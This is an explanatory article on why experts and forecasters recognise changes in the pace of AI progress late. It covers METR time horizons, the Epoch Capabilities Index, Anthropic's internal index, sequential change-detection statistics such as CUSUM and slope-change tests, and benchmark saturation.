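# Why experts and forecasters recognise changes in the pace of AI progress late

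## What a change of rate is, and the steps between the change and its recognition

AI capability forecasting is the attempt to predict what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do, and when. Much of it relies on trend lines. Researchers test each new model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems, plot the results against the models' release dates, draw a line through the best results and extend it. This method works as long as the slope of the line stays the same. On the most widely used public measures, the line became steeper in 2024. The internal test results of one developer, Anthropic, show a second increase in slope from late 2025. People who follow these trends closely often revise their forecasts only months after such a change.

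A regime change is a lasting change in the process that produces a trend. The recognition lag is the time from the start of a regime change until forecasters revise their forecasts because of it. A forecaster can shorten the lag by reacting to every surprising result, but will then raise more false alarms, announcing a change of rate when none has happened.

### Three ways to leave a straight line

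Suppose a developer finishes a new model every six months. The first four models can complete tasks that take a skilled person 10, 20, 40 and 80 minutes, so each model doubles the result of the one before. On an ordinary graph these points curve steeply upward, which makes steady doubling look like acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, each doubling takes up the same height and the points lie on a straight line. The slope of the line is its rise per unit of time, here two doublings a year.

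The line predicts 160 minutes for the fifth model, but suppose the model reaches 320. The table shows three invented continuations beside the old trend, all in minutes.

| Month | Old trend | One model above the line | Level shift | Change of slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 24 | 160 | 320 | 320 | 320 |
| 30 | 320 | 320 | 640 | 1,280 |
| 36 | 640 | 640 | 1,280 | 5,120 |

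If the fifth model was a single outlier, later models fall on the old trend line. After a level shift, which is a one-off jump, every later model stays one doubling above the old line, and the slope stays the same. If the slope changes, the gap widens from one doubling to two and then three. In the last column, the rate rises from two doublings a year to four at month 18, which is the breakpoint, the date at which the slope changes.

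The difference matters to a forecaster because a level shift of this size brings every later milestone forward by only six months, while the change of slope halves the time from the breakpoint to any milestone. Yet the score at month 24 is identical in all three cases, so forecasters can't tell them apart at that date by fitting lines to the scores. They need scores from later models or information from outside the series.

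A real trend may not have a clear breakpoint. Epoch AI's report *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curve shapes on four measures of AI progress. On three of the measures, the best predictions came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and one for all other models. There was a jump between the lines, and the line for reasoning models was steeper. Several smoothly bending curves also predicted well. On such a curve the rate rises continuously, with no breakpoint, so the sharp corner in a fitted line is partly a convenient way to describe the trend.

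### The time horizon

The invented minutes are modelled on the time horizon, a measure tracked by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The shortest take a person about a second. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script, and one eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run thirty times faster.

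Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and the researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves. For tasks that people completed successfully, the length is the geometric mean of the successful times. David Rein, a co-author, explains in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that some people take far longer than others, and the geometric mean keeps their times from dominating the figure.

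Each AI model then attempted every task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the probability of success, t the length of the task, h the model's time horizon and β the steepness of the curve. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability. When the task is as long as the horizon, the bracket is zero and p is one half. With natural logarithms and β = 1, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds at 20% of four-hour tasks and 80% of fifteen-minute tasks, so its 80% horizon is fifteen minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons and grew at nearly the same rate.

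The trend comes from a regression of the logarithm of h on release date. The horizon doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240) between GPT-2 in 2019, which had a horizon of two seconds, and o3 in 2025, which had a horizon of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues trust this slope more than any single model's horizon because the errors are largely shared. For example, an unusually easy sample of tasks raises every model's horizon together. Multiplying the horizon by the same factor need not mean the same increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, find that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

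### The Epoch Capabilities Index and Anthropic's version

A single ordinary benchmark is a poor instrument for long trends. Weak models all score near 0% on it and strong ones near 100%, so it separates models only while they are somewhere in the middle, and models now pass through the middle within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many benchmarks into one scale, which Epoch AI maintains as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Their model assigns a capability C to each AI model, and a difficulty D and a steepness α to each benchmark, and looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores through one formula:

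expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Two models that never took the same test can be compared through other models that share tests with both, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met. The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It did not use release dates or computing power, so the roughly straight line in a plot of capability against time was not built into the method. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the current version uses Bayesian statistics to give each model's score a range of plausible values, and includes a model only if at least four of its normalised scores lie between 10% and 90%.

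The formula is also why only differences on the scale have meaning. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves C − D unchanged, and so every predicted score. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving every α also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. The data therefore fix neither a zero nor a unit. Epoch AI sets both by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models. These values don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable, because the same data would have given 67% if Epoch AI had chosen 30 and 50.

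The slope of a trend in ECI scores also depends on the anchors that set the scale. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the best ECI score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Different anchors would change both numbers but not their ratio, about 2.3, so the ratio is the meaningful measure of a change of rate.

The ECI is measured in points, which can be plotted without taking a further logarithm. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that when the ECI was new, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon, so a straight trend in the ECI should look roughly straight on a logarithmic chart of the time horizon. The FAQ also warns that each refit with new data can slightly shift the scores of old models, so a chart of 2024 drawn today is not quite the one forecasters had then.

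Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has its own version of the ECI, the AECI, which it introduced in April 2026 in the system card (a developer's published account of a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. The AECI draws on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. It adds a view of one developer's trend that can include models the public has never used. AECI scores are not comparable with ECI scores because few models and tests link the internal results to the external ones.

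To look for a change of rate, Anthropic fits two straight line segments to its record-setting models and divides the later slope by the earlier one. In April the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models served as the breakpoint. The range was that wide because the result depended heavily on one new model with large error bars, and Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the steeper trend would continue. In *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on the same model, a forecaster asks whether the jump was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend, which is the same question an observer would face at month 24 of the table.

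### Five steps from a change to a revised forecast

The recognition lag consists of five steps:

1. The change begins inside a laboratory.
2. A model shows it.
3. Outsiders can see that model.
4. The data suffice to distinguish the change from noise.
5. Forecasters believe it and revise.

A shift in the research process begins before any score reflects it. A laboratory may adopt a better training method months before it finishes a model that benefits from it. Anthropic made a related point when it said that the rate of improvement up to Mythos Preview reflected the effort that went into building that model, and that the model's own effect on later models was still to come.

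Then people outside the company have to learn about the model. In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which Anthropic had given it access to internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models from that assessment, which finished training in July, August–September and September–October. METR's report came out more than three months after the first of them finished training.

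METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. An earlier system card had put the speed-up at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that the new figure is higher because it includes models not yet on the market. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that the public models alone could support the view that there was a single jump at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it, but that the internal models rule this out. If so, insiders could already see that the rate had changed when outsiders still had grounds to think it was a one-time jump.

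Company publications do not fully close this gap. METR also compared non-public data with a risk report that Anthropic had published in August, and judged that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Even after a model is public, its score is uncertain. Epoch AI's September data put Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 points, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. That interval is 6.5 points wide, which is more than five months of progress at 14 points a year. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, one method could detect a doubling of the pace two to three months after it began, but it also raised many false alarms.

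In hindsight, this stage looks shorter than it was. An analyst dates a breakpoint using data from both sides of it, so the fitted date can be earlier than anything an observer would have noticed at the time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the 2024 acceleration to April using the ECI and to October using the time horizon. The first reasoning models, its likely cause, came out in September. A forecaster who revised in December was therefore eight months late by the April date but only two months late by the October one.

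Only the last step depends on the forecaster's judgement and habits. Suppose the invented developer releases each model three months after finishing it, and the change begins at month 18. The first model to show the change is finished at month 24 and released at month 27, but its score fits all three columns of the table, so outsiders have to wait for the next model, which is released at month 33. A forecaster who takes three months to check the result and revise their forecast publishes the revision at month 36. The recognition lag is eighteen months, and better judgement of the scores could have shortened it by at most three.

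A late forecast may be nobody's error if the delay arose before outsiders had data that could settle whether the pace had changed. But someone who knows that trends sometimes break can assign a break some probability in advance, and a forecast that ruled one out was overconfident even if no released model had yet contradicted it.

### Experts and forecasters

A domain expert knows AI from building or studying it. A forecaster assigns probabilities or dates to future events, revises them as evidence arrives, and is accountable for their accuracy. Some domain experts are also forecasters.

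Experts have the biggest information advantage over forecasters when they work inside an AI laboratory. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assesses an Anthropic risk report, mentions internal test suites, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff use the models. The public cannot inspect any of this evidence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledges in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that outside observers find it hard to judge how fast progress is accelerating because most research happens within the leading laboratories. Experts at universities are in much the same position as forecasters. METR's staff fall between laboratory insiders and outsiders because they had access in the first half of 2026 to the most capable internal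 models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

Inside information can also mislead. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest internal model made them up to twelve times as fast. According to Infobae, METR treated those answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same factor. Employees also see rival companies only from outside, while forecasters can use public scores to compare all the companies, though some months late.

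## How much data it takes to show that a trend has changed

Forecasters who follow the strongest AI models have few data points. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the top model on the ECI has changed 17 times, and the median model held first place for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. That makes about seven new points a year at the frontier, each with some error. Statisticians use the term sequential change detection for the task of deciding, as each new data point arrives, whether the underlying process has changed. Much of the early work concerned factories, where an inspector repeatedly takes samples from a machine and must decide after each one whether to stop the line or wait for the next.

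### The cumulative sum test

The inspector could look only at the latest sample and raise the alarm if it is far enough from normal. This rule, called the Shewhart chart, is still common in industry. But *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) points out that it ignores all earlier samples. This matters most when the change is small. Five results in a row that are each slightly too high can be strong evidence of a change, even if none is remarkable alone.

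In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a rule that uses the earlier samples too, the cumulative sum test or CUSUM. After each observation the inspector updates a running total:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + ℓ_t)

Here ℓ_t is the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of the ratio of the latest observation's probability under the new regime to its probability under the old one. It is positive when the observation fits the new regime better. The inspector raises the alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold h.

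The log-likelihood ratios are negative on average before a change, so the total keeps falling back to zero, and positive on average afterwards, so the total climbs. Without the floor at zero, a long period without a change would build up a large negative total that later evidence of a change would first have to cancel. The floor also makes it unnecessary to know when the change began, because at every step S_t equals the evidence for the new regime counted from whichever starting date makes that evidence strongest.

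The table uses an invented series. A "surprise" is how far an observation is above the old trend, in standard deviations. Surprises average 0 under the old trend and 1 under the new one, which begins at observation 5. If the scatter follows a normal distribution, each observation's log-likelihood ratio for the new trend over the old is its surprise minus one half.

| Observation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
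|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 0.2 | −0.6 | 1.7 | −0.9 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Log-likelihood ratio | −0.3 | −1.1 | 1.2 | −1.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Running total S | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 3.2 |

With a threshold of 1, an inspector raises a false alarm at observation 3. With a threshold of 2, the alarm comes at observation 7, the third under the new regime, and with a threshold of 3, it comes at observation 8.

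### Why fewer false alarms mean a longer delay

Xie and colleagues give a harder case, in which the average of a noisy series rises by only a tenth of the usual scatter after observation 500. Nobody could see the change in a plot of the raw data. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detects the change 60 observations after it happens. Lowering the threshold to 1 would speed up detection, but it causes a false alarm at observation 112 in the same series.

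Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, turned this trade-off into a problem with a mathematical answer. As the survey *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) explains, Lorden considered only rules that run for at least γ observations, on average, before a false alarm, and looked for the one with the shortest delay in the worst case. CUSUM with a threshold of h = log γ meets the condition, and when false alarms are rare its delay is close to the shortest possible. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal in Lorden's sense, provided that the observations are independent and the observer knows both regimes. The delay is approximately

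delay ≈ log γ / D

where D is the average log-likelihood ratio of an observation after the change. The logarithm arises because noise alone pushes the total up to h only through a run of luck, and the probability of such a run shrinks exponentially as h grows. The waiting time for a false alarm therefore grows exponentially with h. After a real change the total climbs by about D per observation, so the delay grows only in proportion to h.

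In the table's example, D is one half. An inspector who accepts one false alarm per 100 observations waits about 9 observations to detect a real change. The wait rises to about 14 observations for one false alarm per 1,000, and to about 18 for one per 10,000. Each tenfold reduction in false alarms adds 4.6 observations to the delay.

When false alarms are rare, log γ / D is also a lower limit on the delay of every rule. A forecaster who consistently detects changes sooner than this has either accepted more false alarms or used information from outside the series.

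### How evidence of a new slope builds up

The formula above assumes a jump to a new level, after which every observation carries the same expected amount of evidence. A change of slope starts with almost no visible effect and then grows. Cao, Xie and Gebraeel (2015), in *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection*, worked out this case for machines such as aircraft engines, whose sensor readings begin to drift when a part wears out. The evidence in each observation grows with the square of its distance from the old line, so the second observation after the break carries four times as much as the first and the third carries nine times as much. The total grows roughly as the cube of the number of observations, and the delay is about

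delay ≈ (6h / Δ²)^(1/3)

where Δ is the extra rise per observation divided by the scatter. Of all the evidence that five observations provide, the first two supply only a eleventh. A forecaster who waits one release longer therefore gains much more than a proportional share of certainty.

People often judge a new model by its gain over the previous record instead of its distance from the trend line. This discards evidence, as Cao and colleagues explain. Subtracting one score from the next turns a change of slope into a change of level, which looks simpler, but the difference contains the errors of both scores, so its error has twice the variance of a single score's. In their engine data, a drift that was clear in the original readings almost vanished after the subtraction.

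### A doubling of the rate, worked through

Suppose an index has risen by 14 points a year, which is about the recent rate of the ECI, and the rate then doubles to 28. Suppose also that a new frontier model appears every two months and that scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 2 points. The doubling therefore adds 14/6, or about 2.33, points per release.

If the forecaster knows the old line and is sure that no level shift has occurred, the whole distance above that line counts as evidence of a new slope. The first model after the break should be 2.33 points too high and the second 4.67. Weighted in the best way, the two together give

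√(2.33² + 4.67²) / 2 = 2.6 standard errors

A standard error is the typical size of the error that scatter causes in an estimate. If the trend had not changed, chance would produce a result of 2.6 standard errors or more in about one of every 220 tests. The forecaster first has evidence this strong four months after the break.

If the new models might also have made a one-off jump, their height above the old line no longer counts, because a jump could explain it, and only the slope among the new models does. With n evenly spaced models, the standard error of that slope is 2/√(n(n² − 1)/12) points per release. With four models this is 0.89, and 2.33/0.89 is again 2.6. The forecaster has had to wait eight months for the same strength of evidence.

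The table gives the expected evidence, in standard errors, for this doubling and for a smaller increase from 14 to 18 points a year.

| Releases since the break | Months | 14 to 28, no level shift | 14 to 28, level shift possible | 14 to 18, no level shift | 14 to 18, level shift possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.2 | none | 0.3 | none |
| 2 | 4 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 6 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
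| 4 | 8 | 6.4 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 12 | 11.1 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 16 | 16.7 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 20 | 22.9 | 10.6 | 6.5 | 3.0 |

For the smaller increase, the evidence passes 2.6 standard errors at about 12 months if the forecaster can exclude a level shift, and at about 20 months otherwise. At 20 months, a trend rising at 18 points a year is nearly 7 points above the old line, which is about six months of progress at the old rate. A modest acceleration can therefore make forecasts badly wrong before anyone can demonstrate it from the scores.

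Caution about false alarms accounts for little of these delays. By the formula for slope changes, a forecaster who excludes level shifts and accepts one false alarm in five years needs about 2.5 releases to detect the doubling. Accepting only one in fifty years raises that to 2.9, which adds less than a month. Allowing for a possible level shift adds four months. If models came out every month instead of every two months, with the same scatter, the wait would shorten by only about a fifth, because the extra rise per release would also be smaller.

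### What the example assumes

The scatter of 2 points is a round figure between two estimates from Epoch AI's September data. The thirteen record-setting reasoning models have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points around their trend line. Epoch AI's 90% band for the next model, which also allows for errors in the scores and in the line, was 8 points wide in June 2026, equivalent to a standard deviation of more than 2 points. With a scatter of 1.2 points, the doubling would take three releases to detect with a level shift and two without.

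Several other assumptions make the waits shorter than they would be in practice. The forecaster in the example knows the old trend line exactly. If they had to estimate it from thirteen earlier models, the evidence after two releases would fall from 2.6 to 2.0 standard errors, and they would need a third release. The forecaster also knows when the break occurred and runs a single test instead of checking after every release. Each extra check and each extra candidate date makes a striking result more likely to occur by chance.

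The figures are also averages, so when the expected evidence is 2.6 standard errors, the actual result falls short of that half the time. For a 90% chance of passing 2.6, the forecaster needs about three releases (six months) in the easier case and six releases (twelve months) in the harder one. The calculation also assumes that the errors of successive models are independent. If one developer's models happen to suit the benchmarks, several of its releases in a row may lie above the trend line and look like stronger evidence of a change than they are.

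Finally, the rate in the example doubles overnight, and gradual changes take longer to detect. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) found this for every detection method it compared on simulated changes in how common a disease is. If the index's rate rose evenly from 14 to 28 points over a year, the forecaster would need five releases instead of two to reach 2.6 standard errors, even with the old line known and no level shift. The rate would probably rise gradually like this if AI systems took over more and more of AI research.

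Climate scientists have the same problem. In *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024) searched four records of global temperature from 1850 to 2023 for an acceleration since the 1970s and found only limited evidence of one. They also calculated how large an acceleration would have to be for their methods to detect it. According to UC Santa Cruz (2024), a change in 2012 would have needed to raise the rate of warming by at least 55% to be detectable in 2024, and an increase of about 35% in 2010 would become detectable only around 2035. A considerable surge could therefore have occurred without being detected. Similarly, a forecaster who tests after six months for a change from 14 to 18 points a year, and finds none, has learned very little about whether the trend has changed.

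### A simulated early-warning system

Ho and colleagues tested whether benchmark scores could serve as an alarm for a sudden acceleration, such as one caused by AI systems automating AI research. They used simulated data, so they knew the true answer. In the simulation, capabilities rise along a straight line that becomes steeper at a chosen date, such as the start of 2027, while benchmarks keep getting harder at the old rate. The standard settings include about 60 models a year and 30 benchmarks over a decade. Each model takes a random quarter of the benchmarks, and only scores between 5% and 95% are kept.

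The detection method estimates the true capabilities from the scores alone, as the ECI does. It then fits two joined line segments to the frontier models, estimating the date of the break as well, and raises an alarm if the later slope divided by the earlier one exceeds a set threshold. It detects a doubled rate in two to three months when noise is moderate and all models speed up together.

That is faster than the four to eight months in the worked example, partly because the simulated conditions were easier. Each model's capability scattered by 0.05 units on the paper's scale, about one month of progress at the usual rate. The two models that anchor the ECI are 0.84 units apart, so the scatter corresponds to about 1.2 ECI points. Sixty models a year also supply far more scores than the handful of record holders, although only the frontier models enter the final fit. Noise had the largest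 effect. Detection took about four times as long when noise rose from half the baseline to four times the baseline. It also took longer when only a quarter of the models sped up.

Fourfold and eightfold accelerations took almost as long to detect as a twofold one, which surprised the researchers. In theory, a bigger change of slope should be much easier to detect, so the alarm rule may have delayed detection. The ratio of two slopes is least reliable when the later segment contains few models, so noise as well as real changes can trigger a rule based on a high ratio very early.

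The false alarms fit that explanation. In simulations without any acceleration, the method falsely detected one in 38% of cases on average, with rates ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance of a real doubling in the period. Even if the method never misses one, an alarm raises that probability only to about 23%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method as a prompt for further investigation, combined with other evidence, and they call it ad hoc. Epoch AI's summary for general readers gives the two-to-three-month figure but leaves out the false-alarm rate.

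On real data, the same method placed a break in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The ratio of 1.95 was just below the method's alarm threshold of 2, although the data ran to November 2025, more than a year and a half after the estimated break. A threshold equal to the change one hopes to detect is a poor choice, because if the rate truly doubles, the estimated ratio will fall below 2 about half the time, however much data accumulates.

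### Why a break is easier to find in hindsight

An analyst who looks back has models on both sides of the break. For example, fifteen models might be released two months apart, with the same scatter of 2 points and a rate that doubles from 14 to 28 points a year. The analyst estimates both the old line and the change of slope from these models, and assumes there was no jump. If the rate changed at the eighth model, the evidence for a break is 4.9 standard errors. If it changed at the thirteenth, the evidence is only 2.0, even though the amount of data and the size of the change are the same. The evidence is weaker because only two models show the new slope, and someone watching live is always in this position at first.

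The live observer also has to decide after every release whether the trend has changed, and so has many chances to be wrong, while the analyst can run one test on the finished series. Methods for real-time detection are also underdeveloped compared with those for testing after the event, according to *Fast Online Changepoint Detection*, a paper on regression models.

The less often data arrive, the longer the gap between the estimated start of a change in trend and its detection by a live test. *Detection and Estimation of Local Signals* (2020) applied a live test for changes of slope to daily COVID-19 case counts, with a 5% chance of a false alarm within a year. The test detected an increase on 26 February and dated its start to about five days earlier. It detected another in the middle of July and dated its start to the last week of June. The February gap spanned about five daily observations,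 which would take ten months to collect for an AI frontier that produces a record every two months.

According to the COVID-19 study, the usual normal approximation can understate the risk of a false alarm early in an epidemic, when there are few observations. A forecaster with three or four new models also has few observations, so the true error rate is probably higher than the nominal one in 220.

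### Why an extra parameter always improves the fit

A bent line always fits the points on a chart at least as well as a straight one, so it can look persuasive even when the trend has not changed. Analysts usually choose the line that minimises the sum of squared distances to the points. A straight line is a bent line whose two slopes are equal, so letting the slopes differ can reduce this sum but cannot increase it. With real data the sum nearly always falls, even without a change in the trend, because the extra slope fits some of the noise. In the extreme case, the analyst can put the break just before the last model and make the line pass exactly through that model's score.

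Searching for the date of the break also makes a false positive more likely. *Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022) describes a test that calculates, for every possible date, how much a change of slope there would improve the fit. The best of these dates has to meet a stricter threshold than a date fixed in advance. If ten dates each had an independent 5% chance of looking significant when the trend hadn't changed, at least one would do so about 40% of the time. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

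One remedy is to charge a penalty for each parameter. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is

BIC = n log(RSS / n) + k log n

where n is the number of points, k the number of parameters and RSS the sum of squared distances from the line. Lower values are better. With thirteen models, a break that adds a second slope and a date has to reduce the sum of squares by about a third before the BIC prefers it to a straight line.

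The other remedy is to test a curve on data that wasn't used to fit it. If the trend hasn't changed, a curve with an extra parameter that lets it bend will have fitted noise, and will usually predict the results of later models worse than a simpler curve.

### Epoch AI's test of four measures

Epoch AI used this second approach in April 2026, when it compared eight curve shapes on four measures of progress. The measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index that combines several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. In the candidate curves below, t is time and the other letters are fitted values.

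| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | constant |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning models and all others | differs between the two groups, with a possible jump |
| Piecewise line | one line, or two with a breakpoint, chosen by BIC | changes once at most |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | rises steadily |
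| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | grows by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | becomes infinite at a finite date |

The procedure, expanding-window cross-validation, imitates a forecaster who updates as models appear. Epoch AI first fitted each curve to only the early data (up to June 2024 for the ECI) and measured how far each curve's predictions were from all later scores. It then added the next observation, refitted the curves and measured again, repeating these steps until the data ran out. It recorded the errors for the next observation and for periods of 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It had chosen six months as the main period in advance, which prevented it from picking whichever period favoured a particular curve.

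Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways. One version used only models that set a record, and another used the numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into daily values, so that an increase in the number of releases alone would not look like faster progress. One of these drew lines between successive records. To test how secure the top-ranked curve was, Epoch AI removed single observations, or a tenth of the daily values at a time, and checked whether a different curve then ranked first. It calls this an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

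The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, three of the four measures, showed strong evidence of acceleration. The curve that fit best gave reasoning models their own trend, on which they progressed two to three times as fast as other models. It combines a jump in level with a change in slope, and this combination takes the longest to disentangle while the data are still coming in. The size of the change is less certain than its existence. An Epoch AI analysis of the ECI with one breakpoint, in April 2024, found that the rate rose from about 8 to about 15 points a year, slightly less than double. Fitting separate lines to reasoning and other models gives a higher ratio of 2.3.

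On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI's suggested explanation is that WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, has not concentrated on that setting. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and developers have trained models intensively, so the acceleration may be narrower than the headline result suggests. But the WeirdML index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to estimate the earlier trend reliably, so the straight line is weak evidence that the pace of progress there stayed constant.

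Cross-validation kept later scores out of each fit, but hindsight still shaped the list of candidates. Epoch AI included a separate line for reasoning models because by 2026 it was clear that the distinction mattered. A forecaster in the autumn of 2024 could not have fitted that line. OpenAI released the first two reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, on the same day in September, and two scores from one date give no slope. The next record came in December with o1. That was enough to fit a line, but there was no extra point to show how far scores scatter around it. The first such point among the record holders was Gemini 2.5 Pro, at the end of March 2025, more than six months after reasoning models first appeared.

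## Why a real acceleration and a measuring artefact can look the same

A statistical test can establish that the measured trend in AI progress has changed, but not why. The models may have started improving faster, or something about the measurement may have changed. A flawed measurement can also hide a real acceleration. Some real accelerations soon fade.

### When models outgrow the test

Saturation on an ordinary benchmark makes progress look slower than it is. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which all frontier models since 2024 have scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so even a much better model could hardly score higher.

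METR can put an upper limit on a model's time horizon only if the model fails some of its tasks, and the best models now fail few. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. That was twice the estimate for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. But the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to about 8 or 20 hours.

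When a test has few long tasks, the time-horizon formula predicts similar scores for models with quite different horizons. If β is 1 and the test includes five tasks that each take a person 24 hours, a model with a 12-hour horizon should solve a third of them, or 1.7 on average. A model with a 20-hour horizon should solve 45%, or 2.3, which is only about half a task more. Repeated attempts add little information, because a model often gets the same result on a task every time. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon on every attempt and failed another third on every attempt.

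At the long-run rate, the best horizon would have risen from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 to about five hours by February 2026. The lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is also about five hours, so a result that looked like a dramatic acceleration was barely consistent with no acceleration at all.

Saturation can also hide an acceleration. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It gave Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", and only 5 of its 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR had also tested an early version, which its researcher Alexander Barry describes as notably less capable than the one Anthropic launched in April. A point plotted at 16 hours is therefore a minimum for a weaker model than the one launched. Longer tasks would help, but Lee calculates that timing one person on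 a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to attempt it.

### How modelling choices move the time horizon

METR's *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results* (Barry, March 2026) examines how much the results depend on METR's own decisions. METR had just corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which had penalised steep success curves. The penalty tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, making progress look faster than it was. The correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

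Barry then tried other defensible choices. The table gives their effect on Opus 4.6, the model most sensitive to them because it was closest to the limit of the test.

| Analysis | 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 11 h 59 min |
| Same steepness for every model | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
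| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

The version with the same steepness for every model best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. Barry also found that the standard method can lower a model's horizon when its record improves. If METR counted every task under 15 minutes as solved, the horizon of Opus 4.6 would fall from 12 hours to 9. The model occasionally fails very easy tasks, and the logistic curve can fit those failures only by sloping gently, which makes it cross 50% at a longer task length.

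The result for private tasks depends almost entirely on RE-Bench, a set of five public AI research tasks. On one of them, Opus 4.5 failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry suspects that the drop only reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result.

The adjustment for task lengths corrects for tasks that look long only because the people who attempted them were slow or a researcher guessed too high. Such overestimates are most common among the longest tasks. Barry's correction is very uncertain and, for the best models, could plausibly be anything from zero to 60%.

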